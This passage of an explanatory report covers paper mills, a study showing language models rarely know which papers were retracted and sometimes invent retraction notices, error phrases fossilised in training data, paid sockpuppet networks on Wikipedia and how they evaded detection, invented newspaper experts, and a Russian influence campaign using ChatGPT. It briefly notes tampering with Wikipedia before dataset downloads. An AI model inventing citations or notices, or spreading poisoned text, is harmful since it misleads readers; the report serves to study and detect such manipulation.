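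Nearly all the papers had authors at Chinese institutions, and in about three quarters the first author worked at a hospital. The papers appeared in 99 journals, but 15 of those journals published 68.7% of them. One journal, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, published 166. More than nine in ten papers had at least one citation, and the median was 11, counting citations before and after retraction. The most cited paper had 131.

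The concentration in a few journals may partly reflect which journals looked for paper-mill articles. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues acknowledge that undetected articles may be quite different from the detected ones.

Pharmakon could be an example of that difference. Its 117 journal articles appeared in 56 journals, none of which published more than eight. An editor with one or two of them would have had little chance of noticing a pattern, which may be one reason so few were retracted. The pattern became obvious only when McIntosh searched across publishers for the network's name.

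Journals took a median of nearly two years to retract the papers in the 2022 study, which gave web crawlers plenty of time to copy them.

### Do language models know about retractions?

A retraction helps a chatbot's users only if the model connects the notice with the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. All the models had training data from at least nine months later. He chose papers that had received a lot of attention on social media, to give the models the best chance of having learned about the retractions.

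Thelwall used three models that anyone can download and run offline. He gave each one a paper's title and abstract, asked whether a journal had retracted it, and requested the reason and the text of the notice. In a follow-up test, he gave the models thousands of ordinary published articles and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its methods.

| Model | Retracted papers recognised, out of 161 | Articles said to contain "clear errors", range across journals |
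|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 58–95% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 97–100% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 (12%) | 58–86% |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have produced such agreement on at most about one. Thelwall thinks the models were trained on overlapping data. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to check the first. For 125 of the papers, all three wrongly answered that there had been no retraction.

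Even when a model gave the right answer, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted, but listed fabricated data among the reasons. The journal's notice referred to the origin of the materials, the measurements and how the authors had processed the data.

The models rarely claimed falsely that a paper had been retracted. Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals published by MDPI. Given only the title and abstract, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims, an error rate of 0.11%, though nearly half the responses were missing or in the wrong format. For some of the false claims, the model invented a detailed retraction notice.

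Because retractions are rare, most of a model's "yes" answers can be wrong even when its rate of false alarms is low. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues counted about 58 retractions for every 100,000 papers published between 2004 and mid-2022. If someone asked Thelwall's models about 100,000 typical papers, and they performed as well as they did on his famous examples, they would on average recognise about nine of the 58 retracted ones. At the error rate for titles and abstracts, they would also wrongly report about 57 sound papers as retracted, so only about one "yes" in seven or eight would be correct.

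A "no" is even less informative and barely changes the odds that a paper was retracted, because the models answered "no" for about 85% of the retracted papers and nearly all the others. Their answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that the models had searched that text and not drawn on anything they had learned. Thelwall could not tell whether the models had failed to store the information or had stored it in a form that a title and abstract did not retrieve.

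The three models, all from 2025, can't pick out the articles that deserve retraction, because they find "clear errors" in nearly every published article. A newer model with web search could look for retraction notices, and developers could supply retraction lists to their systems. But neither would help with 117 of the 120 Pharmakon papers, which have not been retracted.

The same limit applies to archives that publishers license to AI companies. Wiley and the owner of Taylor & Francis both announced such deals in 2024. A publisher knows which of its own papers it has retracted and could remove them before handing over an archive, which a web crawler can't do. But it could not remove papers it had yet to investigate. Taylor & Francis retracted 119 *Bioengineered* papers in October 2026, too late to exclude them as retracted from an archive supplied in 2024. The buyer would also need to receive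 later retractions.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The Pharmakon studies followed citations and grants and did not test language models. A clearer example of false material passing from papers into models is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique. *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI* (Abel, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated mistakes, one in document scanning and one in translation.

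The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" first arose when someone digitised journal pages from the 1950s and the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in English in papers by Iranian researchers. This was probably a translation error, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (The Conversation, 2025), Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology investigated how the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reached AI systems. They gave language models snippets from the original papers and checked whether they continued with that phrase or a sensible one. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. The researchers concluded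 that it had entered through the newer model's training data, most likely from Common Crawl. They call such an error a "digital fossil" because it is so hard to remove from a model. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* lists Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers as other routes into training data.

GPT-3 had no search tool, so it must have learned the phrase in training. How the phrase got into the training data is less certain, because OpenAI has not released the corpus and outsiders can't search it as they could search FineWeb for the Nepenthes pages. The snippets led the models towards the phrase, so the test can't show how often a model would use it in ordinary conversation.

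By early 2025 nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", according to a Retraction Watch report quoted in the Languagehat post of the same name. One article, from 2024, had an Elsevier editor as its senior author, and Elsevier said it was "content" with the wording. Sleuths treat the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, much like a tortured phrase. It is now harder to interpret because an honest author could have picked it up from a chatbot while polishing their English.

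## The Wiki-PR and Orangemoody accounts on Wikipedia

A paper mill has to bribe or impersonate a journal editor, but on Wikipedia anyone can become an editor by opening an account. Other volunteers decide whether that person's work stays. They check new articles, watch old ones and argue about changes on public discussion pages, usually knowing one another only by username. The Signpost, a newsletter about Wikipedia written by its volunteers, reported in *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* that the English edition had at most about 35,000 active editors a month in 2015.

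Wikipedia's *notability* standard requires a business to have extensive media coverage before it can have an article, and company websites, press releases and passing mentions don't count. Many businesses fall short, and some will pay anyone who promises to get them an article. Two operations, Wiki-PR and Orangemoody, sold this service through hundreds of accounts that posed as volunteers with no stake in the subject. That was enough to give an advertisement the standing of an encyclopedia article, so the accounts didn't need to claim a degree or a professorship.

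### Wiki-PR and its network of editors

Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in Austin, Texas, in 2010. The firm told customers that it would edit their pages through a "network of established Wikipedia editors and admins". Admins are volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts. Dice Insights' *Wikipedia and the War on Sockpuppets* (2013) quotes the firm's claim, on its website, to build, manage and translate pages for more than 12,000 people and companies.

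The volunteers who exposed the firm started by investigating its accounts, in a case filed under the username Morning277. By September 2013, more than 50 people had made over 900 edits to the case's discussion page. They had confirmed 323 sockpuppets and suspected 84 more, according to a Daily Dot report quoted in Macdrifter's *The Battle to Destroy Wikipedia's Largest Sock Puppet Army Link* (2013). The only known network of similar size, Bambifan101, had 249 confirmed accounts and 236 suspected.

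Paid editing was already a familiar problem. infoDOCKET's *Wikipedia extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013) lists earlier cases that the volunteers' newsletter had covered, including one about diploma mills in 2007 and one about the PR firm Bell Pottinger in 2011. This case stood out for its number of accounts. A fan or a crank with many accounts usually has a favourite subject, so hundreds of accounts praising unrelated companies are hard to explain unless somebody is paying for the praise.

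The newsletter The Signpost named the firm on 9 October 2013 in *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013). Its reporters had telephoned Wiki-PR and received no response. They found that the hidden accounts had created, edited or maintained "several thousand" articles for clients, as The Washington Times (2013) reported later that month. That is well short of the 12,000 customers the firm claimed. The firm may have counted translations or pages it only monitored, or exaggerated to attract business.

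### Getting past the volunteers

An account on the English Wikipedia gains some rights automatically once it is four days old and has made ten edits. The edits can be trivial, such as fixing a comma or adding a link to another article. After a few weeks of this, the account looks like it belongs to a newcomer who is learning the site.

*Sock farming*, an unofficial essay by Wikipedia volunteers, describes people who create many accounts, give each an editing history, and hold them in reserve until they need them or can sell them. The essay adds that machine learning has greatly reduced the labour needed in the early stage, because software can now make the harmless edits that people used to make.

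Once a network has several such accounts, they can vouch for one another. One publishes an article, another marks it as checked, and a third defends it if someone proposes deletion. Other volunteers see three people who agree. In Goldman's terms, the second and third accounts are non-discriminating reflectors, since they would approve the article whatever its merits.

References also helped disguise the promotional articles. Wikipedia expects an article to rest on independent coverage, but footnotes can look like independent coverage when they aren't. Some websites publish nearly anything contributors send them, under a name and layout that resemble a news organisation's. A volunteer with a long queue of new pages may count the footnotes without opening them, though opening them would often reveal a promotional piece that the company could have written itself.

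### Orangemoody's protection fee

On 31 August 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that volunteers had blocked another 381 accounts. They called the case Orangemoody after the first account they identified. The Orangemoody operators looked for customers among people whom Wikipedia had just turned down, whereas Wiki-PR, as far as anyone knew, had waited for customers to come to it.

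The group searched rejected drafts, and sometimes deleted articles, then contacted the people involved and offered to get the page published for a price. Rejected drafts made good sales leads because anyone can read them and they show who wants an article badly enough to write one. The online magazine Slate reported in September 2015 that Wikipedia's administrators called this practice "a new wrinkle" in paid editing.

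ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam And Extensive Cybercrime Syndicate* describes how the group sought more money from customers who had already paid for an article to be published. A member would use one account to threaten to delete the article, then another to assure the customer that it would be safe for $30 a month. "The Orangemoody crew manufactured that crisis," said Andrew Lih, a journalism professor and longtime Wikipedia editor. The threat was believable because most of the articles did fall short of the notability standard, so an honest volunteer might have deleted them too.

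The targets included a holiday company, an online toy shop, a stunt double and a contestant from the television show *Britain's Got Talent*, all of whom The Independent interviewed. Dan Thompson, the holiday company's general manager, told the BBC he had tried to create a page for the business that June.

Administrators deleted 210 articles connected with the group. If the subject of every article had paid the monthly protection fee, the group would have received $6,300 a month, on top of whatever it charged for publication. Its real income is unknown. The investigation looked only at activity on Wikipedia, not financial records.

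Orangemoody's customers could also expose it. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Identifies, Bans Blackhat Editors* reports that the signs Wikipedia listed included complaints to particular administrators about demands for payment, or about articles that had disappeared after somebody paid. Paper mills rarely have this problem, because a doctor who buys a place in an author list would have to admit misconduct to complain.

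### From a suspicion to a block

Most investigations begin when an editor notices something odd, such as several accounts that work on the same few articles, use similar language or copy one another's habits. The editor opens a *sockpuppet investigation*, a public page where the editor sets out the evidence and others can add to it.

Wikipedia keeps nearly every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Volunteers can therefore look for linked accounts by comparing wording, checking whether one account starts where another stops, and seeing whether two accounts are ever active at the same moment. According to the Foundation's announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (2015), the Orangemoody edits were so similar that volunteers concluded one coordinated group had made them.

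The next step is *CheckUser*, a tool that only a small group of trusted volunteers can use. It shows an account's technical traces, including its IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and details of the browser and device. Two accounts that share an IP address and a device and write about the same toy shop probably belong to the same person or office.

CheckUsers may not search this data without a prior suspicion. The rule exists to protect privacy, but it also reduces false accusations. Among 35,000 active editors there are about 612 million possible pairs. Suppose, using a made-up rate for illustration, that two unrelated people had a one-in-a-million chance of looking identical to the tool. A search of everyone would turn up about 600 innocent pairs. If an editor's suspicion first narrowed the field to 20 accounts, there would be only 190 pairs, and the chance of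 even one coincidental match would be about one in 5,000.

In practice, coincidental matches between accounts aren't spread evenly, because everyone in a university library may share an IP address. CheckUsers therefore read the technical data together with the editing history.

Wikimedia also keeps most of the data for only about three months, so a CheckUser often can't compare a new account with one that volunteers blocked last year. Wikipedia's *Long-term abuse/ItsLassieTime* tracks a person with roughly 200 confirmed accounts since 2008. It warns that the technical data is probably too old to reveal new accounts unless they are active at the same time as others under investigation. When the data is too old, volunteers have to identify the person by habits alone.

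CheckUser is weakest against separate people working for the same employer. If a firm hires 40 freelancers who each work from home on their own laptop, the tool will show 40 unrelated people, because its data doesn't include who pays them. William Beutler, a consultant who advises companies on Wikipedia, told ThinkProgress that Wiki-PR had "made themselves hard to track", though he thought Orangemoody was by far the more serious operation. The CheckUsers could trace Orangemoody's accounts to a cluster of IP addresses.

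Two administrators of the French Wikipedia got around this problem in 2020 by posing as customers and asking firms that sold Wikipedia editing for examples of past work. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reports that the French volunteers shut down more than 200 accounts as a result. They believed that about 80 belonged to PR firms and that the other 120 or so were probably company PR staff who edited only the article about their own employer. The method works whether or not the freelancers share an address, because the firm supplies the link between them. But it requires the firm to show its past work to a stranger, and after 2020 a careful firm would have good reason to refuse.

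### Real people and the 2014 disclosure rule

Wiki-PR argued that its editors were real people, not one person using many accounts. The firm's chief executive called the ban unfair.

The defence may well be partly true, which would explain why the accounts were hard to connect. But 40 freelancers whose client wants the article published give a reader little more assurance than one freelancer with 40 accounts, because all of them are paid to reach the same conclusion.

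The Foundation's executive director, Sue Gardner, took almost two weeks to release a statement after the Daily Dot's report of 8 October 2013. In November the Foundation sent Wiki-PR a cease-and-desist demand, and in June 2014 it changed the terms of use for all its websites. As TechCentral.ie summarises the rule, anyone who edits for pay must now disclose their employer, client and any other affiliation for which they receive compensation. Wikipedia also advises paid editors not to edit the relevant articles directly.

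Wikipedia therefore still allows paid editing, as long as editors disclose it. Volunteers don't have to argue about whether an account is a sockpuppet or a real freelancer, since both break the rule if they conceal a client, but the rule doesn't help volunteers find that client. It mainly changes the behaviour of people who want to comply, and the people behind Orangemoody, which appeared a year later, did not. Former employees say that Status Labs, a firm French and Fisher started in 2012, went on editing clients' articles despite the ban on Wiki-PR.

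In 2015, the Foundation's staff took part in the Orangemoody investigation and announced the result themselves, whereas two years earlier they had only monitored the volunteers' work. Wikipedia's protection of anonymity made stronger measures difficult. A criminal case would require identifying the people behind the accounts, and Beutler doubted that the Foundation would help. Volunteers discussed limiting the number of accounts per IP address, which might have inconvenienced Orangemoody but would not have stopped freelancers working from 40 homes.

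### Grouping edits by meaning

Comparing what people write may connect them when technical data can't. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tried this on edits about Russia and Ukraine, using *semantic clustering*. The software turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then groups the texts with similar lists. Edits from accounts that keep making the same point should therefore end up close together, even if the wording differs.

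ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) covered 13,483 revisions by 1,988 editors, or about seven each, and sorted them into 176 clusters. Some clusters brought together suspicious accounts. One contained ten editors, eight of whom Wikipedia had blocked for reasons that included vandalism and sockpuppetry. Another contained nine editors and four sockpuppets, and the two most prolific sockpuppets were linked to a single user. All the sockpuppets' edits in that cluster updated a table comparing two countries, including the sizes of their armies.

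But the clusters did not reliably separate legitimate edits from illegitimate ones, and the same examples suggest why. Most of the edits in the first cluster came from a dispute over whether to write "Ukraine" or "the Ukraine". People on opposite sides of that dispute use almost the same words, so software that measures similarity may well group them together. The second cluster included updates to the size of an army, a routine job that any conscientious editor might do. The software can find people who edit the same topics, but ordinary collaborators on Wikipedia also do this.

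ISD proposes using the method to pick out accounts whose edits are extremely similar, so that people can examine them more closely. This would give CheckUsers the starting point they need without a search of everyone's private data.

Clustering edits by meaning would probably have worked less well against Wiki-PR than against a political campaign. A campaign repeats its message, but a PR firm writes about unrelated clients, such as a software company and a dentist, so its edits would fall into different groups. Habits that persist across subjects, such as the order of an article's sections or the websites it cites, would be better clues. A group of accounts that all cite the same obscure "news" site about unrelated companies would be worth investigating.

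### Covert edits in 2025 and 2026

Firms kept selling Wikipedia edits, and the best-documented recent case ran for about a decade. In January 2026, Claire Wilmot of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that the firm, Portland Communications, had paid a contractor to edit Wikipedia covertly for its clients. She cited six former employees who described work for Qatar, which wanted criticism of its human rights record to be less prominent before the 2022 World Cup. The edits added caveats to negative coverage or buried it beneath more favourable material, and they obscured references to a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

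Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before, so this time it used a middleman. One former employee recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught". The changes were also small. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told TBIJ that professionals prefer small, incremental changes because these are more likely to last. A volunteer has to approve a new article about a toy shop, but an extra clause in a long article about a country may go unnoticed.

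Wikipedia eventually banned the contractor's network of 26 sockpuppets on suspicion of paid editing, but the ban did not reveal who the clients were. Wilmot learned about Portland from people who had worked there. Most were probably bound by strict confidentiality agreements, and TBIJ spent months winning their trust. She told Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, that she then checked what they said against Wikipedia's public edit records. Portland did not respond to TBIJ but told The Guardian that it strictly follows the guidelines of all social media platforms.

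Blocking an account also leaves its edits in place until somebody undoes them. The network had removed criticism and independent evaluations from the article on AGRA, a billion-dollar agricultural organisation in Africa backed by the Gates Foundation. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports that Wikipedia reversed the changes after the exposure. A reader or crawler that visited between the block and the reversal would have found a flattering article with no sign that the accounts behind it had been blocked.

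Other cases are discovered within weeks. On 21 September 2026 an account called 4hgoat rewrote the article on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona. It deleted a description of him as a "moderate Democrat" and added his appearance on a 2019 panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later it added that opponents had called him a socialist. An administrator restored the earlier text on 8 October, by which time people had viewed the page about 10,800 times.

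*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Some shared devices and locations. Others revealed their connection by restoring deleted text within minutes or hours of an earlier account's block. Nine of the accounts made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the midterm elections, mostly on candidates in five districts that Republicans held and Democrats hoped to win. The changes to Shah's page matched Republican attacks on him, but this does not establish who ran the accounts.

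Much of the text 4hgoat added to Shah's page would pass a fact-check. Shah appeared on the panel, and opponents called him a socialist. The account distorted the page through what it removed and what it chose to put in its place. Checking each sentence against a source would miss this, but comparing the page with its previous version shows it immediately.

These two cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who ran two or more accounts deceptively, according to Mantzarlis. That figure covers many years, includes vandals and quarrelsome hobbyists as well as paid editors, and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught.

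### Invented references and hidden addresses

Language models have made references easier to fake. Each footnote in Wiki-PR's articles needed a web page to point to, even if the page was worthless. A chatbot can write a whole article with footnotes to books and papers that don't exist, and the person who pastes it into Wikipedia may not know the sources are invented. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a rule that lets administrators delete chatbot-written pages without the usual week of discussion if the text shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it. These signs include invented references and sentences in which the chatbot addresses its user.

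Some invented references, such as dead links, are easy to catch. A made-up ISBN has only about a one in ten chance of being valid, because the last digit depends on the others. But the papers by nonexistent authors that Brzozowski and Chung found on Zenodo have genuine DOIs, so a footnote to one of them would lead to a real page with a title, an abstract and a download button. To catch the fake, a volunteer would have to check whether the journal exists.

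Investigators have lost one public source of evidence. Wikipedia used to display the IP address of anyone who edited without an account, and reporters could look up who owned it. In March 2015, reporters used this method to trace edits to articles about Eric Garner and other victims of police violence back to the New York police. Since November 2025, the English edition has shown a temporary username instead, which lasts for up to 90 days. Administrators and some experienced volunteers can still see the address.

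It is not known how much this has hurt detection. It should make little difference to cases like Wiki-PR and Orangemoody, whose operators used registered accounts. Wikipedia never displayed the IP addresses of registered accounts, and CheckUsers can still look them up. Ten months after the change, the 4hgoat investigation found shared devices and locations. The change probably affects journalists and academics more, because they could once catch a careless government office without asking Wikipedia for help.

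### Wikipedia's share of training data

AI developers generally give Wikipedia more weight than its size would suggest. According to figures OpenAI published in 2020, Wikipedia supplied 3% of GPT-3's training text. OpenAI used the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl collection at all. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore appeared in training roughly eight times as often as a sentence from an ordinary web page in that collection. Few developers now publish such figures, so Wikipedia's weight in current models is mostly unknown.

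Wikipedia also reaches models by other routes. Its text is free to reuse, so many websites copy it, and those copies can enter a corpus as ordinary web pages. Chatbots with a search tool can read the current article. Someone could tamper with articles just before a developer downloads a copy of Wikipedia, a known risk that researchers have tested.

There is much better evidence of how long the text in these cases stayed up than of any effect on a model. Wiki-PR and Orangemoody came before today's chatbots, and volunteers had deleted Orangemoody's 210 known articles years before OpenAI assembled GPT-3's corpus. Portland's edits are a more plausible source of contamination, because they were small and some lasted for years in articles that developers would have had good reason to include. But a model's favourable answer about Qatar or AGRA would be hard to trace to the edits, since both clients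 had also published plenty of favourable material under their own names.

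## Invented experts in newspapers and a think tank with borrowed names

Unlike Wikipedia, which relies on volunteers, newspapers pay people to decide what to print. But a junior reporter on a busy news website may have to write ten stories a day, and an email with a ready-made expert quote saves a phone call. Rob Waugh has investigated invented experts since 2025 for Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication. At first he thought AI was the cause, but he later told NeoMam, a PR agency that has helped with his research, that much of the problem comes from newsrooms that print this material uncritically.

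### From a shop's website to a newspaper

The customer is usually a business that wants links from newspapers so that it ranks higher in search results. Newspapers have little reason to link to a business just because it asks, but they often quote experts and name the companies those experts work for. The business therefore pays an agency to supply experts.

Some agencies send out press releases that contain a whole story, such as a pest controller's tips for getting rid of rats. Others answer journalists' requests through press response services such as Qwoted and Pressflow, which forward each request to people who have signed up as experts. Alex Cassidy, NeoMam's managing director, says many PR agencies have long written comments on behalf of real experts. Now a chatbot can write the comment and an image generator can supply a face, so an agency no longer needs a real person to attribute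 the comment to.

Dr Eleni Nicolaou, the supposed art therapist whom Waugh exposed in September 2026, had the online presence a journalist might look for. The paint-by-numbers shop Davincified listed her as its expert in residence, and she had profiles on Facebook, LinkedIn and Qwoted, where journalists could find her. Forbes used her advice on self-care in July. Vice included her in an article about a wall colour that might calm an anxious dog, and Netmums in one about the best colour for a baby's nursery. The website Psychology published her account of helping someone "finally feel their grief", which must be invented if she does not exist.

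Her 30 or so appearances probably include repeats. The Yahoo article seems to be a copy of the one in Tom's Guide, so a single quotation appeared in two well-known outlets without a second journalist having to contact her. Waugh asked her by email and on social media who she was, and got no answer. Qwoted removed her after her details turned out to be false.

Barbara Santini, who lasted longer, appeared in the British media dozens of times as an Oxford-educated psychologist. Her employer was Peaches and Screams, an online sex toy shop. Her subjects included the effects of the Covid pandemic, the importance of vitamin D and the health benefits of playing darts, according to Savage's *News Hoax* (The Guardian, 2025).

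Press Gazette questioned her identity in April 2025, in an investigation that ISPR's *Virtual reality* (2025) reproduces. Someone using her name replied on WhatsApp and threatened to involve lawyers. The blog post *Who would believe it?* (2025) quotes the message, in which the sender insisted that "my credentials and professional affiliations are a matter of record". Such a reply does not establish who sent it. By 19 April major outlets had deleted whole articles that featured her, and in January 2026 Waugh stated that she does not exist.

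When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the title online with a notice, but a newspaper that deletes an article often leaves only a dead link. Anyone who saved the article earlier then has no easy way to find out what was wrong with it.

### How many experts are invented

Press Gazette and NeoMam have published three figures, and each counts something different.

| Figure | Who counts | Which articles |
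|---|---|---|
| More than 50 names in over 1,000 stories | People who do not appear to exist | Cases that Press Gazette had found |
| 24 of 250 articles (9.6%) | People who do not exist, whom nobody could trace, or who had no name | The 50 most recent matching articles from each of five titles |
| 33% of experts | People whom nobody could trace, or who showed no evidence of the expertise they claimed | At least 50 matching articles from each tabloid |

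The list of 50 names is a minimum, because it includes only those that somebody has already noticed. Three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, had more than 20 invented experts between them, and Press Gazette documented over 500 stories that drew on MyJobQuote's press releases. If the total of 1,000 stories includes these, as it probably does, this group of companies was responsible for about half. Its experts mostly gave tips on subjects such as gardening and interior design, but some also advised readers on gas safety, where mistakes can be fatal.

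*Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) calculated a rate by starting from articles instead of known fakes. NeoMam searched The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star for phrases such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends". The researchers checked the experts in each title's 50 latest matching stories against company websites and LinkedIn profiles. They chose these five titles because all had published apparent fakes before. The search phrases are also typical of stories that PR agencies supply. The 9.6% rate is therefore a poor guide to British newspapers in general, or even to everything in those five.

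Some of the 24 cases are beyond dispute. The company Global Work and Travel admitted that its widely quoted travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was not real, and called her "an editorial byline and representative voice". Others were harder to judge. Press Gazette questioned a relationships expert from a website for extramarital dating, partly because a photograph of her in The Scottish Sun also appeared under the names of porn actresses. It took her off its list after the website replied that it had not supplied the photograph and that she had worked in the business for 14 years.

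AI detectors can mislead in a similar way. Waugh and Ponsford ran articles through Pangram and portraits through Identifai, two detection services, and the services flagged several of the suspects as AI-generated. But a real plumber might use a chatbot to tidy up his tips and an image generator to improve his portrait. A high score is a good reason to ask the company about the person, and the company's answer is better evidence than the score.

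Waugh and Ponsford's count of 24 excludes real people with doubtful expertise, such as an e-commerce specialist from a carpet company who gave advice on pest control. NeoMam included such people, which is probably the main reason its figure is so much higher. The two samples may overlap, since NeoMam worked on both and used the same kind of search.

NeoMam's staff looked for each expert on their company's website, then on trade and review sites, and finally on social media. They could not trace 46% of the experts in home and gardening sections, compared with 15% in finance. As a PR agency, NeoMam has an interest in the result, because invented experts compete with its clients for newspaper space and a striking statistic brings it publicity. It acknowledges that failing to trace someone doesn't prove the person is invented. A good gardener with no website or social media accounts would count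 as untraceable.

The check can also miss fakes. Nicolaou had a page on the shop's website and profiles on two social networks, so a hurried researcher might have accepted her as real.

How many of NeoMam's untraceable experts were invented depends on two rates that nobody has measured. Let f be the share of experts in the sample who are invented, d the share of invented experts whom the check flags, and g the share of real people whom it flags. Then:

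0.33 = f × d + (1 − f) × g

| Invented experts flagged (d) | Real people flagged (g) | Share invented (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 43% |
| 100% | 33% | 0% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show that the 33% could occur with almost no invented experts or with a great many. Trying to trace a sample of people known to be real would measure g and so narrow the range considerably.

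On 6 October 2025, someone shared a link to Pressflow on X, and 37 people signed up within a couple of hours. Pressflow rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were genuine. One applicant, a supposed nutritionist, appeared on her company's website behind what looked like a three-foot banana. This was the service's worst day, so the proportion of suspected fakes is probably much lower in an ordinary week.

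### Invented staff and invented reporters

Some fakes rely on the reputation of a real organisation. In the spring of 2026 a website called News-USA Today quoted Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF says that none of these staff members exists. It tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site also quoted an invented EFF "Executive Director Jared Cohen".

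An organisation can recognise this kind of fake at once because it knows who works there. It is unclear whether a person or a chatbot made up the names, but a chatbot seems more likely, because Brzozowski and Chung found that models often reuse a few stock names such as Marcus Chen. There is also no sign that a shop planted the names to get a link. EFF suggests a simpler motive, that AI-written news costs less than paying journalists.

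In other cases the invented person is the reporter. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Press Gazette investigation into four apparently fake freelancers who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in Forbes, HuffPost and other outlets. A company run by three Australian brothers published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. After the news site Futurism asked about them, the company deleted dozens of profiles and later conceded that the bylines "did not identify real people", according to GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*. A newspaper emailed by a fake expert has a chance to catch the deception, but this company had created the fake authors itself.

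### The International Burke Institute

News-USA Today attached invented people to a real organisation. The International Burke Institute (IBI), which presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv, instead used the names of real people, some of whom had never heard of it. It lists hundreds of experts, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

The institute's main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, which ranks nearly 200 countries on seven areas, including economics, military strength and "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka (2026) reports in *International Burke Institute* that the United States ranks first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. Putting the United States first may make the index look impartial. The institute's country reports are less restrained, especially about France, Germany and other critics of Russia's war in Ukraine.

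On 25 August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) linked the institute to a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. They wrote their instructions in Russian and asked for social media posts, mostly in English, with no linguistic signs of a Russian author. Posts promoting the institute then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users.

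OpenAI found the institute's website while investigating these posts. OpenAI's models had not written the articles there. Its staff reviewed 36 articles credited or otherwise linked to the listed experts and found that 34 had been published elsewhere first. One, on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, was by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, but the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham. Another, a Migration Policy Institute study of migration governance, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, a professor of food science in Melbourne.

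OpenAI suggests that the wrong names helped to hide where the articles came from. In Howell's case a mix-up seems at least as likely, because she shares a first name with one of the real authors, Kate Hooper. Someone looking for a picture of Hooper may have found one of Howell instead. The institute changed the credit to Hooper after OpenAI's report came out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). An institute that had worked with either woman would have been unlikely to make that mistake.

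The website also carried an article about Germany that referred to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the alliance of social democrats, liberals and greens. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer would have no reason to use it. Like a tortured phrase in a mill paper, the word is a clue to how somebody produced the text. It points to machine translation from a Slavic original, but not to a particular country.

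Journalists and researchers then asked the listed experts about the institute. At least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were on the list, and none had heard of the institute. Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned of his supposed role only when reporters contacted him. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University found that the site had correctly credited her with a genuine article, but she had no connection with the institute. Two other listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded.

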